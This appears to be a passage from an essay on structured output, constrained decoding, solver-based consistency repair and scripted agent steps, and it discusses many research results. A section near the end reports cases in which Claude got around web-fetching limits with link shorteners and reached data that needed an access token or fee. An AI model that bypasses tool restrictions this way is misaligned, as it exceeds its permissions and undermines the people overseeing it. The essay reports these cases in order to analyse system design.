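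Experiments in *Constrained Decoding* on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters support the proof, but the scoring favours the mask. An answer in correct JSON counts as a failure if the model wraps it in the marks that usually surround code. This is why Gemma 2 9B scores 0% in school mathematics when asked for JSON and 87% when a mask enforces it. Lee and colleagues scored answers more leniently and found a small loss from the mask instead of a gain. In both studies, the prompt and the format matter more than the mask.

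### Valid but wrong

Hard limits on output can do much more damage to small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on simple tasks with exact answers. The schema had room only for an answer.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Answer is right | 19.7% | 11.0% |
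| Answer is right and a program can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits the schema but is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

How serious this loss is depends on whether a person or a program reads the output. For a person, who can recover a right answer from broken JSON, accuracy nearly halves. For a program, which can't, accuracy barely changes, but most of the failures it could detect as broken JSON are now valid JSON with wrong answers.

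Another test had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema, whether or not the software enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

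According to the proof, this shouldn't happen. The entries generated without enforcement already fitted the schema, so a mask that allows everything in the schema can't have made the right ones less likely. Either the software was stricter than the schema, perhaps about spacing or the order of the fields, or something else differed between the runs. Ray did find that one model scored differently in two software packages. The result is weak evidence against masking in principle, but a good reason to test the software before relying on it.

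Elaborate schemas can also cause problems for larger models. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard competition problems and a long schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A second prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Fan didn't use token-level masks, so the experiment tests only the effect of asking for a format.

| Share of problems solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
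|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 89% | 89% | 62% |
| Detailed prose | 89% | 81% | 54% |
| Detailed JSON | 89% | 53% | 34% |
| Detailed JSON, four times the length limit | – | 84% | 36% |

Haiku's score fell mostly because half of its JSON answers hit the length limit before they were finished. GPT-4o-mini never hit the length limit and still did badly. Fan suggests that a model near the limit of its ability can't handle the problem and the format at once, while a stronger model has capacity to spare. But when Fan later reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in the company's service. If that is right, the format can start to hurt a strong model's performance even when the prompt stays the same.

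Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96% to 91% on harder competition problems, a drop that could be due to chance. With time to think before answering, it scored 95%.

### Reasoning first, format afterwards

Nearly all of these researchers recommend the same remedy: let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the format only to the answer.

This works for two reasons. First, a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a schema with room only for the answer removes most of the computation. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o solved 17% of the hard problems when the schema had only an answer field, and 59% when it also had one for reasoning. Second, once the model has reasoned to an allowed answer, it gives that answer most of the probability, so the kept share L is close to 1 at every step and the mask distorts almost nothing. If the traveller's model first writes that the Museum of Modern Art is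 closed and that a day at the beach would suit the family, it will probably begin its answer with "Beach".

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do this in a single call. The model writes freely until it produces the token that normally ends a text. The program then switches on the mask instead of stopping, and the model adds its answer in JSON, which takes 5 to 20 more tokens. Llama 3 8B solved 78% of the school mathematics problems this way, compared with 49% in Tam and colleagues' tests with JSON from the start. But most of that gap came from the earlier study's setup. In the same team's later experiments with proper JSON prompts, the figures were 78% and 72%.

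The program has to turn on the mask at the right moment. When an opening brace could also trigger the mask, it sometimes interrupted the model's reasoning, and accuracy in mathematics fell by more than 30%.

Lee and colleagues tried two calls, in which the model first answers freely and then formats its answer. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and made two worse. Letting the model think privately before giving a formatted answer improved 43 but made 11 worse, mostly on logic puzzles. Neither remedy fully worked when the format affected the whole text. Models wrote worse essays and reports when they had to use LaTeX, a typesetting language. Removing the markup barely changed the scores, so the judge's view of the markup didn't explain the drop. A second call recovered only part of the loss, and thinking first sometimes increased it.

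Ray's evidence on the smallest models suggests the same, but is more limited. In a side study with 20 examples per type of task, models got 27% right when an enforced schema allowed only the answer, 37% when the schema began with a short explanation, and 41% when they solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

### Format, validity and reasoning

A mask can enforce more than a format, and *Constrained Decoding* separates three kinds of constraint. A format constraint requires a certain structure, such as JSON with any text in the answer field. A validity constraint uses something known about the answer, such as that four names must give four letters. A reasoning constraint controls how the model thinks, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

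The next table shows accuracy on the four-letter task, with free reasoning before the answer.

| Model | No mask | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Enforcing the format made a difference only for models that often got it wrong. The validity constraint helped all five models, because they often reasoned correctly and then miscopied the result. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". When the mask required a fourth letter, it wrote "oyaa". Some of the other corrections only removed spaces between letters, which an ordinary program could have done afterwards.

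Reasoning constraints had mixed results. The opening phrase usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on competition problems. People often know what a valid answer looks like but not the best way to find it.

### Choosing one option from a list

A program that asks the model to pick from a list imposes a validity constraint. The constraint rules out some answers, not just some ways of writing them, so the list has to contain the right one. If the program also accepts only the choice, it leaves the model no room to reason, so the model should get a chance to reason before choosing.

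Numbering the options is an easy way to avoid the distortion in the museum example. If each option has its own token, the model makes the whole choice in one step, and rescaling gives exactly the right odds. Choosing between names that begin with the same word takes more than one step.

The wording of the options matters too. Nguyen and colleagues had four small models classify film reviews and told them to answer "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only these two words had almost no effect. When the mask blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The test was deliberately awkward because the prompt still specified the blocked words. A program that restricts a model to a list of answers should at least include that list in the prompt.

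A forced choice can also hide the fact that every option is bad. Suppose the only three outings left are boat trips and the traveller gets seasick. Without masking, the model would assign 97% probability to the answer that none of them is suitable, and 2%, 0.5% and 0.5% to the three trips. After masking, the first trip has a probability of 67%, which looks like a fairly confident recommendation. If only one trip were left, its probability would be 100%.

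A low value of L, the share of probability that the mask kept, is a warning. Here L is 0.03. Loula and colleagues use L to give less weight to answers for which every allowed continuation was poor. A program could also record L and ask a person when it is very low, but this requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. A low value can also be a false alarm, because a model that gives most of its probability to "Positive" may give very little to "Good" while being right about the film.

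Without a mask, the model might have replied that the traveller shouldn't go on a boat. The program would have rejected this as an invalid choice, and somebody could have looked into it. MAKER discarded badly formatted replies instead of repairing them, but a mask would have prevented the model from producing them. A designer who wants both the mask and the warning can add "none of these" to the list, provided the program can respond sensibly when the model chooses it.

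## Does making local judgements consistent make them correct?

A program can't check a single forced choice for consistency, because it has no other answers to compare it with. If it asks the model many small questions about the same facts, it can look for answers that can't all be true and change the least certain ones. A solver can do this exactly, but it has only the model's answers and can't check them against the facts.

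### Local scores and a joint decision

The idea predates today's language models. Roth and Yih used it in 2004 to extract facts from news sentences, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*. One classifier (a program trained to assign labels) decided whether each name was a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Another decided how each pair of names was related, for example by "lives in" or "killed". Because the classifiers work separately, their labels can conflict. In a sentence about a murder at JFK, the first might label JFK a place while the second labels it the victim, even though "killed" can only relate two people.

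Let p(u, l) be the probability that a classifier gives to label l for item u. Roth and Yih chose the labels with the lowest total cost,

Σ −ln p(u, l), summing over all items u

among the combinations that satisfy the rules. This is the most probable consistent combination if the items are treated as independent. They wrote the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, so that standard software could solve it.

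The table compares separate and joint decisions on precision (the share of reported relations that were real) and recall (the share of real relations that were reported).

| Relation | Precision, separate | Precision, joint | Recall, separate | Recall, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located in | 43.0% | 59.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Works for | 51.6% | 72.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Organisation based in | 84.9% | 90.1% | 36.1% | 36.3% |
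| Lives in | 61.6% | 68.1% | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| Killed | 73.6% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.3% |

The separate classifiers contradicted each other in 5–25% of predictions, and making the decisions jointly eliminated these contradictions. The rules removed many false relations but helped find almost no missing ones. Although its output was consistent, the system still missed roughly half or more of the real relations in four of the five categories.

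### Three letters in a circle

Suppose a historian wants to put three undated letters in order, and a model compares them two at a time.

| Statement | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A came before B | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| B came before C | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| C came before A | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Each statement is more likely than not, but together they form a circle. The weight of a statement with probability p is its log-odds,

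w = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is zero for a coin toss and grows with confidence. A solver looks for the order that keeps the largest total weight, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT. It has to give up at least one statement, so it gives up the weakest and returns the order A, B, C. Adding log-odds amounts to multiplying probabilities, so this is also the order with the largest product in the next table.

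| Order | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 | 35.0% |
| C, A, B | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 22.5% |
| A, C, B | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 15.0% |
| B, C, A | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 | 13.1% |
| B, A, C | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056 | 8.8% |
| C, B, A | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036 | 5.6% |

Each share is the chance that the order is correct, assuming that all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the model's probabilities are accurate, and its errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the solver's order is the best guess, but it is right only about a third of the time. The repair still raises the expected number of correct statements from 1.71 to 1.88 out of three, because the reversed statement, that A came before C, has a 59% chance of being right.

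Now suppose the true order is C, A, B. The model made one mistake, about B and C. The solver keeps this mistake and reverses the correct statement that C came before A, so two of the three statements are now wrong. It also removes the contradiction that might have led the historian to reread the letters.

Many mistakes never produce a contradiction. If the true order is A, B, C and the model is wrong only about the order of A and B, its answers fit the order B, A, C. If it is wrong only about B and C, they fit A, C, B. Only a mistake about A and C makes the answers circular, so the solver can detect just one of the three possible single mistakes.

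Correlated errors are another problem. Suppose the program asks the model in three different wordings whether C came before A, and the model answers yes each time with probability 0.6. The three answers have a combined weight of 1.22, which is more than the 0.85 for B before C, so the solver switches to the order C, A, B. This is reasonable if the answers are independent. But if all three come from the same misreading of one letter, they contain no more information than a single answer, and the solver has overruled a better judgement because a weaker one was repeated. A model that takes shaky handwriting as a sign of youth might even reverse all three pairs, which would make its answers consistent but all wrong.

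### Applying the idea to language models

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses odds in this way to correct a question-answering model. A second model estimates which answers imply or contradict each other, and a MaxSAT solver chooses the best combination. In one illustration, the first model ranks Tbilisi highest as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The solver keeps Tbilisi for Georgia and changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. With different confidences, the same rule could have kept the wrong answer.

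On yes-or-no questions about animals and other things, the method raised a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.831 to 0.914. Consistency with the benchmark's own list of rules rose from 0.835 to 0.920. Mitchell and colleagues then gave the solver that list instead of the estimated relations. Consistency rose further, to 0.934, but F1 fell to 0.862, so the most consistent answers were not the most accurate. (With a larger question-answering model, the estimated relations did better on both measures.)

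A solver also can't choose an answer that the model didn't propose. In a test with questions about pictures, using a solver to choose between a model's top two answers raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. Choosing the right answer whenever it was one of the two would have raised accuracy to 82.4%.

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then question its own explanations in the same way. They kept only branches that ended in a statement for which GPT-3 reversed its verdict when the statement was negated. GPT-3 agreed, for instance, both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero, so its agreement with either statement was not useful evidence. A MaxSAT solver then combined the remaining branches. On one set of common-sense questions, the method reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with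 61.4% for majority voting over separate explanations.

### Contradictions across a case file

In the more recent *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) asked models about five related questions on each case file in a set that included meeting schedules and access rules. The models had to say whether each statement follows from the file, contradicts it, or is left unknown. In one example, a model says that two meetings may overlap and later says that no room is ever over capacity, although the overlap would put too many people in one room.

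The program translates each answer into a formula and adds it to a formal version of the case. If a solver finds that the formulas can't all be true, it returns a conflicting group of answers, and the model can try up to twice to revise them. If both attempts fail, the current answer becomes "unknown". The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Correct answers | Consistent sets of answers | Relative time |
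|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Repair raised accuracy by five points over direct answers, but by only one point over written reasoning. Voting was one point more accurate than repair on all five models in the main comparison, even though it left more than a third of the sets contradictory. Repair mainly provided consistency, with less computation than voting. This may be worth having, since a lawyer can do little with contradictory answers.

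The figures need some caution, because elsewhere in the study DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy is 68% instead of 80%, without an explanation. Consistency can also come from answering "unknown". A system that always gave that answer would be perfectly consistent, because it would commit to nothing. Salla and colleagues report that checking barely changed how often "unknown" appeared. But their check without repair turns conflicting answers into "unknown", and in the second set of figures it made another 30% of DeepSeek-R1's sets consistent. Even if it changed only one answer out of five in each of those sets, about 6% of all answers would become "unknown", but the reported increase is one percentage point.

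A more basic objection is that the solver could have answered the questions itself. If P is the formal case and q the statement, then:

- q follows from the case if P and not-q can't both be true.
- q contradicts the case if P and q can't both be true.
- Otherwise, q is unknown.

If the formal case is correct, two solver calls per question are enough. The model then only has to translate the text, as it does when it writes a problem description for a planner. Asking the model for the answers as well makes sense only where the formal version leaves something out.

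### Conditions that need a reader

Content moderation is such a case, because nobody can write a formula for whether a message is insulting. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, built a system called Logitext for rules that are only partly formal. In one policy, a message is disruptive if

C₁ and C₂ and (C₃ or C₄ or C₅)

C₁ means that the message is directed at a group, and C₂ that the group is defined by ethnicity, gender or a similar trait. The last three conditions stand for bias, violence and genocide. To classify a message, the model judges whether each condition holds, and the solver Z3 computes the result.

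Logitext can also write test messages for a policy, and here the solver and the model take turns:

1. Z3 chooses truth values for the conditions that satisfy the policy and the user's request, such as "disruptive, but without violence".
2. The model writes a message to match them.
3. Further calls to the model judge whether the message meets each condition as intended.
4. If it doesn't, the model receives the failed conditions and revises the message.
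5. If several revisions fail, the program blocks that combination and Z3 proposes another.

When Oh and colleagues asked models to cover all valid combinations by themselves, GPT-5 missed over 99% of those that the solver Z3 could list. With Logitext, even the small GPT-5 nano almost always produced a message that fitted a given request. But Z3 guarantees only the logic, because the model still judges whether a message is biased.

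The results for classification are mixed. In an expanded test with GPT-4o, Logitext beat an ordinary prompt with examples on seven of ten legal and language tasks. But its average accuracy was lower, at 61.7% against 64.4%, because it won by at most 12 percentage points and lost by 12, 28 and 39. In some of the failures, the model misjudged a single condition but gave the right answer when it read the whole text. In others, someone had marked a list of examples as requirements.

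The solver can't detect a misjudged condition here, because any combination of the five truth values is possible and no answer contradicts another. It simply passes the judgements on. If the model judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the system flags a message that is disruptive only because of bias with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.86

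so it misses 14% of such messages. A message that meets none of the conditions causes a false alarm only 0.04% of the time, because at least three judgements would have to be wrong at once. The structure of a rule can therefore hide some errors and magnify others.

Oh and colleagues also ran messages through a policy 100 times with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The model usually judged a given condition correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so a majority vote would have changed little. Labelled examples make these consistent errors easy to find, and rewording the condition may fix them.

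### Leaving contradictions in place

A system can record where a model's answers conflict instead of forcing them to agree. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether it can verify each statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The last column of the table shows how often each combination of answers occurred on difficult science questions, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all now old.

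| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 21% |
| No | Yes | False | 38% |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting evidence | 30% |
| No | No | No evidence either way | 11% |

A model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer.

In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so the 30% of answers that conflict would make any reasoning that used them useless. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't have this effect. They prove that their reasoning method remains sound and complete when a model supplies the truth values. Soundness means that every conclusion the method derives holds under all truth values that make the premises true, and completeness means that it can derive every such conclusion.

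The proof relies on the program storing the model's first verdict on each statement and reusing it, so that the verdicts form a fixed table of truth values. Conversely, any such table could have come from stored verdicts. The logic was already sound and complete for all such tables, so it is also sound and complete for those that a model fills in. The proof doesn't depend on whether the entries are true, so the theorem would hold even for a model that answered at random. The same is true of the proof that a plan made of allowed actions is executable.

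Allen and colleagues tested the accuracy of the verdicts on 400 claims from each of two benchmarks, half of them true. They measured it with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. With one question per claim, the three models scored 0.633 on the science benchmark and 0.657 on general knowledge. Asking twice raised the scores to 0.699 and 0.736, but only on the claims that got a clear result, 59% and 58% of the total. With one question, the models had to give a verdict on every claim, so the comparison doesn't show that asking twice is better than other ways of skipping difficult claims.

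Even so, showing a conflict can be more useful than forcing a decision. In a demonstration with 228 statements about medicines, Allen and colleagues planted false rules, for example that opioids aren't addictive. The program derived 712 conclusions, and GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted with 92 statements, including, for each of the 25 opioids, the claim that it isn't addictive. A pharmacist could go straight to those statements. But the planted errors were well known, so we can't tell from this demonstration how many obscure errors the method would find.

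### When consistency helps

Repair works best when wrong answers are less confident than right ones. Suppose exactly one of two statements is true, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With independent errors, the chance that the weaker one is false is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

If the model is 90% sure of each of two conflicting judgements, the solver has a 0.5 chance of keeping the right one. Confidence helps when the model is less sure of its wrong answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) found this pattern when it put the same questions to Qwen2.5-14B in several languages. The average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across answers, was 0.98 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. Combining the languages let confident answers outweigh less confident ones, and the resulting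 accuracy of 77.0% was higher than in any single language.

The errors must also differ enough for comparison to reveal them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a system only for giving similar answers to different wordings of a question, whether or not they were right. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions still rose from 51.5% to 61.0%. The paper's explanation is that correct answers tend to recur across wordings, while invented ones tend to change. Such a reward would not help with the misjudged conditions in Logitext if the model still misunderstood them after rewording.

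Strong models still contradict themselves, so a solver has inconsistencies to repair. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of its original logic questions correctly, but was consistent across all rewordings of a question only 86.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini had the same accuracy on the original questions but was consistent only 60.3% of the time. Since nearly all the original answers were right, many of these contradictions are probably between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

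Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown them in isolation. Asking about each step separately therefore provides information that the model didn't use while writing, which is a good argument for local judgements.

Enforcing consistency does not help if the rule connecting the judgements is false. When correct judgements break a false rule, the solver has to change at least one of them to a wrong answer to satisfy it.

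## Who supplies the structure, and what happens when it is wrong?

A program that enforces its rules exactly also enforces the mistakes in them. The main objection to the structure-first position is that a hard structure moves the risk from the model's choices to the rules, options and steps that somebody wrote beforehand. The three-day trip with a budget of 100 can go wrong in three such ways.

A missing rule lets bad answers through. Suppose the third day is a public holiday and that day's favourite outing is closed, but the program has no rule excluding it. The program still offers all six affordable trips, although three include the closed outing.

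A false rule excludes good answers. Suppose somebody wrongly assumes that the traveller needs a quiet day after every favourite and adds this rule to the program. The program then removes the trip with favourites on the second and third days from the list.

A missing option can remove the best answer. Suppose the second day's favourite has a half-price afternoon ticket for 20, but the database doesn't list it. With this ticket, all three favourites would cost exactly 100. The model can't choose that trip, however good its judgement, because it isn't in the hypothesis space.

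Let H be the hypothesis space and T the set of answers that are actually acceptable. Soundness guarantees that the system's answer is in H, but the answer is right only if it is also in T. A missing rule lets wrong answers into H, while a false rule or a missing option keeps right answers out of it.

Some of these faults are easier to discover than others. The traveller will notice the missing rule when they arrive at a closed gate. A false rule leaves evidence if the program logs what it rejects. There is no such record of a missing option, because nobody proposed the trip with the cheap ticket.

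### Models that write down the constraints

A model can also supply the structure, as it does when it writes a solver, but it can then make all three kinds of mistake. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested how well six models write such structures. Four of the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, were trained to reason. The tasks were scheduling a meeting, planning a trip around available flights, meeting as many friends as possible in a day, and solving logic puzzles.

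Each model tried 100 problems of each type in three ways. It answered directly, wrote a Python program to find the answer, or wrote a program that passed the constraints to the solver Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

The reasoning models did better by answering directly in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task type, and the other two models did so in 4 of 8. (The paper's abstract gives the first total as 15, not 16.) On trips, writing a program was consistently worse than answering directly. Only the weakest model, Qwen2.5, did better overall by formalising.

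The Python programs also did much worse on harder problems, even though formalising should have had its greatest advantage there. A description grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, while the number of possible answers grows much faster. In 10 of 12 pairings, the programs' success rate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half their rate on the fifth with the fewest.

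To find out why, Amonkar and colleagues read 80 faulty programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5. Most of the faults, including 95% of Qwen3's, were constraints that the model had written incorrectly, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver can't detect such a mistake because 9:16 is also a valid time.

Revision worked well for programs that crashed or found no plan, but a program that returned a wrong plan never triggered it. This makes revision better at correcting rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. If a problem has no solution, a model that has to keep revising until it finds a plan may even drop a correct constraint.

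Some programs contained no constraints. The model had worked out an answer in its reasoning and then written a program that only printed it. Such a program looks like a formal method but provides none of its guarantees, so anyone who relies on model-written solvers should at least check that the constraints are there.

The models in this study are now old, and they had to formalise every problem from scratch with a short prompt, which is the most demanding way to use formalisation. A company that schedules meetings every day would write the constraints once, test them, and have the model fill in only the names and times. The tests could catch a wrong rule before it was used, though the model could still enter a wrong time.

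### When translation helps a small model

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, gave their models a much easier formal language. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the tasks were puzzles about ordering up to seven things. The language could express little more than that one thing or group comes before another, or that something has a fixed position.

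The model had to cite the source sentence for each constraint. A program then compared the constraint with that sentence and corrected some common errors, such as a reversed pair. Finally, a solver tried every possible order. The table shows the share of puzzles solved with this method, with direct answers, with a majority vote over five answers, and with the same solver without the corrections.

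| Puzzles | Model | Direct | Vote of five | Solver only | Solver and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Qwen3 4B | 67.5% | 70.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Before and after | Gemma 3n | 37.5% | 36.7% | 37.5% | 68.3% |
| Fixed positions too | Qwen3 4B | 31.7% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 93.3% |
| Fixed positions too | Gemma 3n | 35.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% | 37.5% |
| Rules about groups | Qwen3 4B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
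| Rules about groups | Gemma 3n | 40.8% | 43.3% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Rules about groups | Phi-4-mini | 18.3% | 13.3% | 0.8% | 4.2% |

Formalising helps when a model is bad at answering puzzles directly but good at translating them for a solver. Qwen meets both conditions on two types of puzzle. On the rules about groups, it already answers well without a solver, so translation only adds a chance to make mistakes. Phi is bad at answering directly, but it is even worse at translating.

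The model had only 128 tokens for each direct answer, including one short sentence of reasoning, but at least 1,024 for a translation. Part of the gain may therefore come from the larger token limit.

Much of the accuracy also came from the corrections. Without them, Qwen's accuracy on the puzzles with fixed positions was 27.5%, slightly lower than with direct answers. Ramírez and Alvarez had selected these puzzles from a public collection because a fixed program could translate them. With that program's translations, the solver got all 120 right, so the language model was the least reliable part of the system and wasn't needed for these puzzles.

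They also removed fixed positions from the formal language, and the solver's success rate fell from 100% to 20.8%. It apparently returned no order for the other puzzles. This is better than ignoring the statements about positions and returning any order consistent with the rest, which would have produced many wrong answers.

### Graphs for chemistry

A structure that people write once suits a laboratory better, because chemists repeat the same kinds of calculation. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for quantum chemistry that works through typed graphs. Each node of a graph is a calculation that accepts only certain types of input, and the arrows determine which calculations may follow. At each decision point, a model picks one of the permitted next steps and fills in its inputs, and a program checks those inputs before starting the calculation.

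In one exercise, the agent had to estimate how acidic a molecule is in water. After a calculation found a stable shape for the molecule, the model chose to calculate its vibrations next. This was sensible because the vibrations show whether the shape is a true energy minimum and are needed for the final estimate. The graph allowed other steps, so the choice took some knowledge of chemistry.

Bai and colleagues compared this system with their earlier one, in which many agents divided up the work. Both used Claude Sonnet 3.7 on six university exercises. The average cost per task fell from $4.67 to $0.92, and the time from about 30 minutes to 7. The number of requests to the model fell from 168 to 9.

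This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the graphs. The new system also keeps large numerical results in the computer's memory instead of passing them through the model, and it no longer has many agents writing to each other. The scores, 88% for the old system and 91% for the new one, are hard to compare because people graded the first and GPT-4o graded the second. The savings are still large enough to be interesting, and they came without an obvious loss of quality.

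Some runs failed even with the graphs. GPT-5 had a 99% chance of fully succeeding in at least one of three runs but only a 54% chance of fully succeeding in all three, both consistent with a success rate of about 81% per run. GPT-4.1 often built a ring-shaped molecule with a double bond that the exercise hadn't asked for. The program checks that a molecule is physically possible, which this one was, but it has no rule that the molecule must match the request. Such a rule would be difficult to write in general.

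Bai and colleagues later wrote instructions for coding agents, based on their experience of designing graphs. The agents used these instructions to build new graphs for extracting information from papers on metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. This division of labour is promising because a chemist can read and correct such a graph before anyone uses it, and then use it many times. People therefore have more chances to find a wrong constraint than they would in a program that a model writes for a single problem.

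### Scripted steps at Salesforce

Businesses have also been moving decisions from models into code. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a system for building customer-service and office agents. In its earlier version, a language model chose every step. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) describes Agent Script, a new scripting language that Salesforce presented in October 2025 as a way to make agents more predictable. Agent Script became generally available in February 2026.

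Salesforce illustrates the change with the example of a bank transfer. Code checks the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. Until every check has passed, the model's list of tools doesn't include the transfer action, so no customer can talk the model into using it. The model still conducts the conversation and explains what went wrong. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that unlocks the transfer, because access to the transfer would then depend on the model again.

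The press presented this as a loss of confidence. The Information reported that executives had told customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes one as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." But Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, rejected this interpretation in an interview for Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said that models remain essential for conversation but become less consistent as processes get more complex, and that 90% consistency isn't enough for a bank or a hospital.

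According to *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, which is sympathetic to Salesforce, the home-security firm Vivint found that its agent wasn't sending customer surveys despite clear instructions. Other Salesforce customers found that models began to skip steps when given more than eight instructions.

These accounts are weak evidence that scripts work better, because Salesforce has a product to sell and none of them includes error rates before and after the change or a test by an outside organisation. They do show that a large vendor found stated rules insufficient for some customers and admitted it.

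Salesforce also acknowledges that scripts can fail. Developers can put checks in a block that runs after the model has responded. But if they mark an action's output for direct display to the user, the system leaves the loop early and skips that block, even though anyone reading the script would reasonably expect the checks to run. In another example, an action stays unlocked after use, and the model calls it repeatedly.

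The bank transfer program may be missing a rule. If a customer asks to send more than the limit, the agent can offer to split the amount into several transfers. That is fine if the limit exists for technical reasons. But if the bank set the limit to cap how much money a thief could take, splitting defeats its purpose, because each transfer passes the local check while the total breaks the global constraint. To prevent this, the program would need to track the total over a day.

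### Limits with a way around them

A missing rule is more dangerous when an agent is persistent enough to find the gap. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

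A limit coded into a tool isn't a hard constraint if the system can get around it another way. If the tool blocks one route to a page but another stays open, the system can still reach the page. A designer therefore has to identify what the rule is meant to prevent and then look for every action that could cause it.

A capable agent that keeps trying to finish its task is much more likely to find a particular gap in the rules than a model that makes occasional random mistakes, which may never find it. Missing rules therefore matter more with such an agent, and better models will probably find more gaps. The proof that every plan contains only allowed actions doesn't help here, because using a link shortener was an allowed action.

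Closing every route at once is safer but limits what can be tested. After these incidents, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This protects real websites from the tests, but the tests can no longer show how Claude behaves on real websites.

### What the structure costs

Somebody has to write the rules, and the compounding argument applies to their mistakes too. If a structure has 50 rules and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A wrong rule also affects every task it applies to, whereas a model's random mistake affects only one. But once somebody corrects the rule, the mistake doesn't recur.

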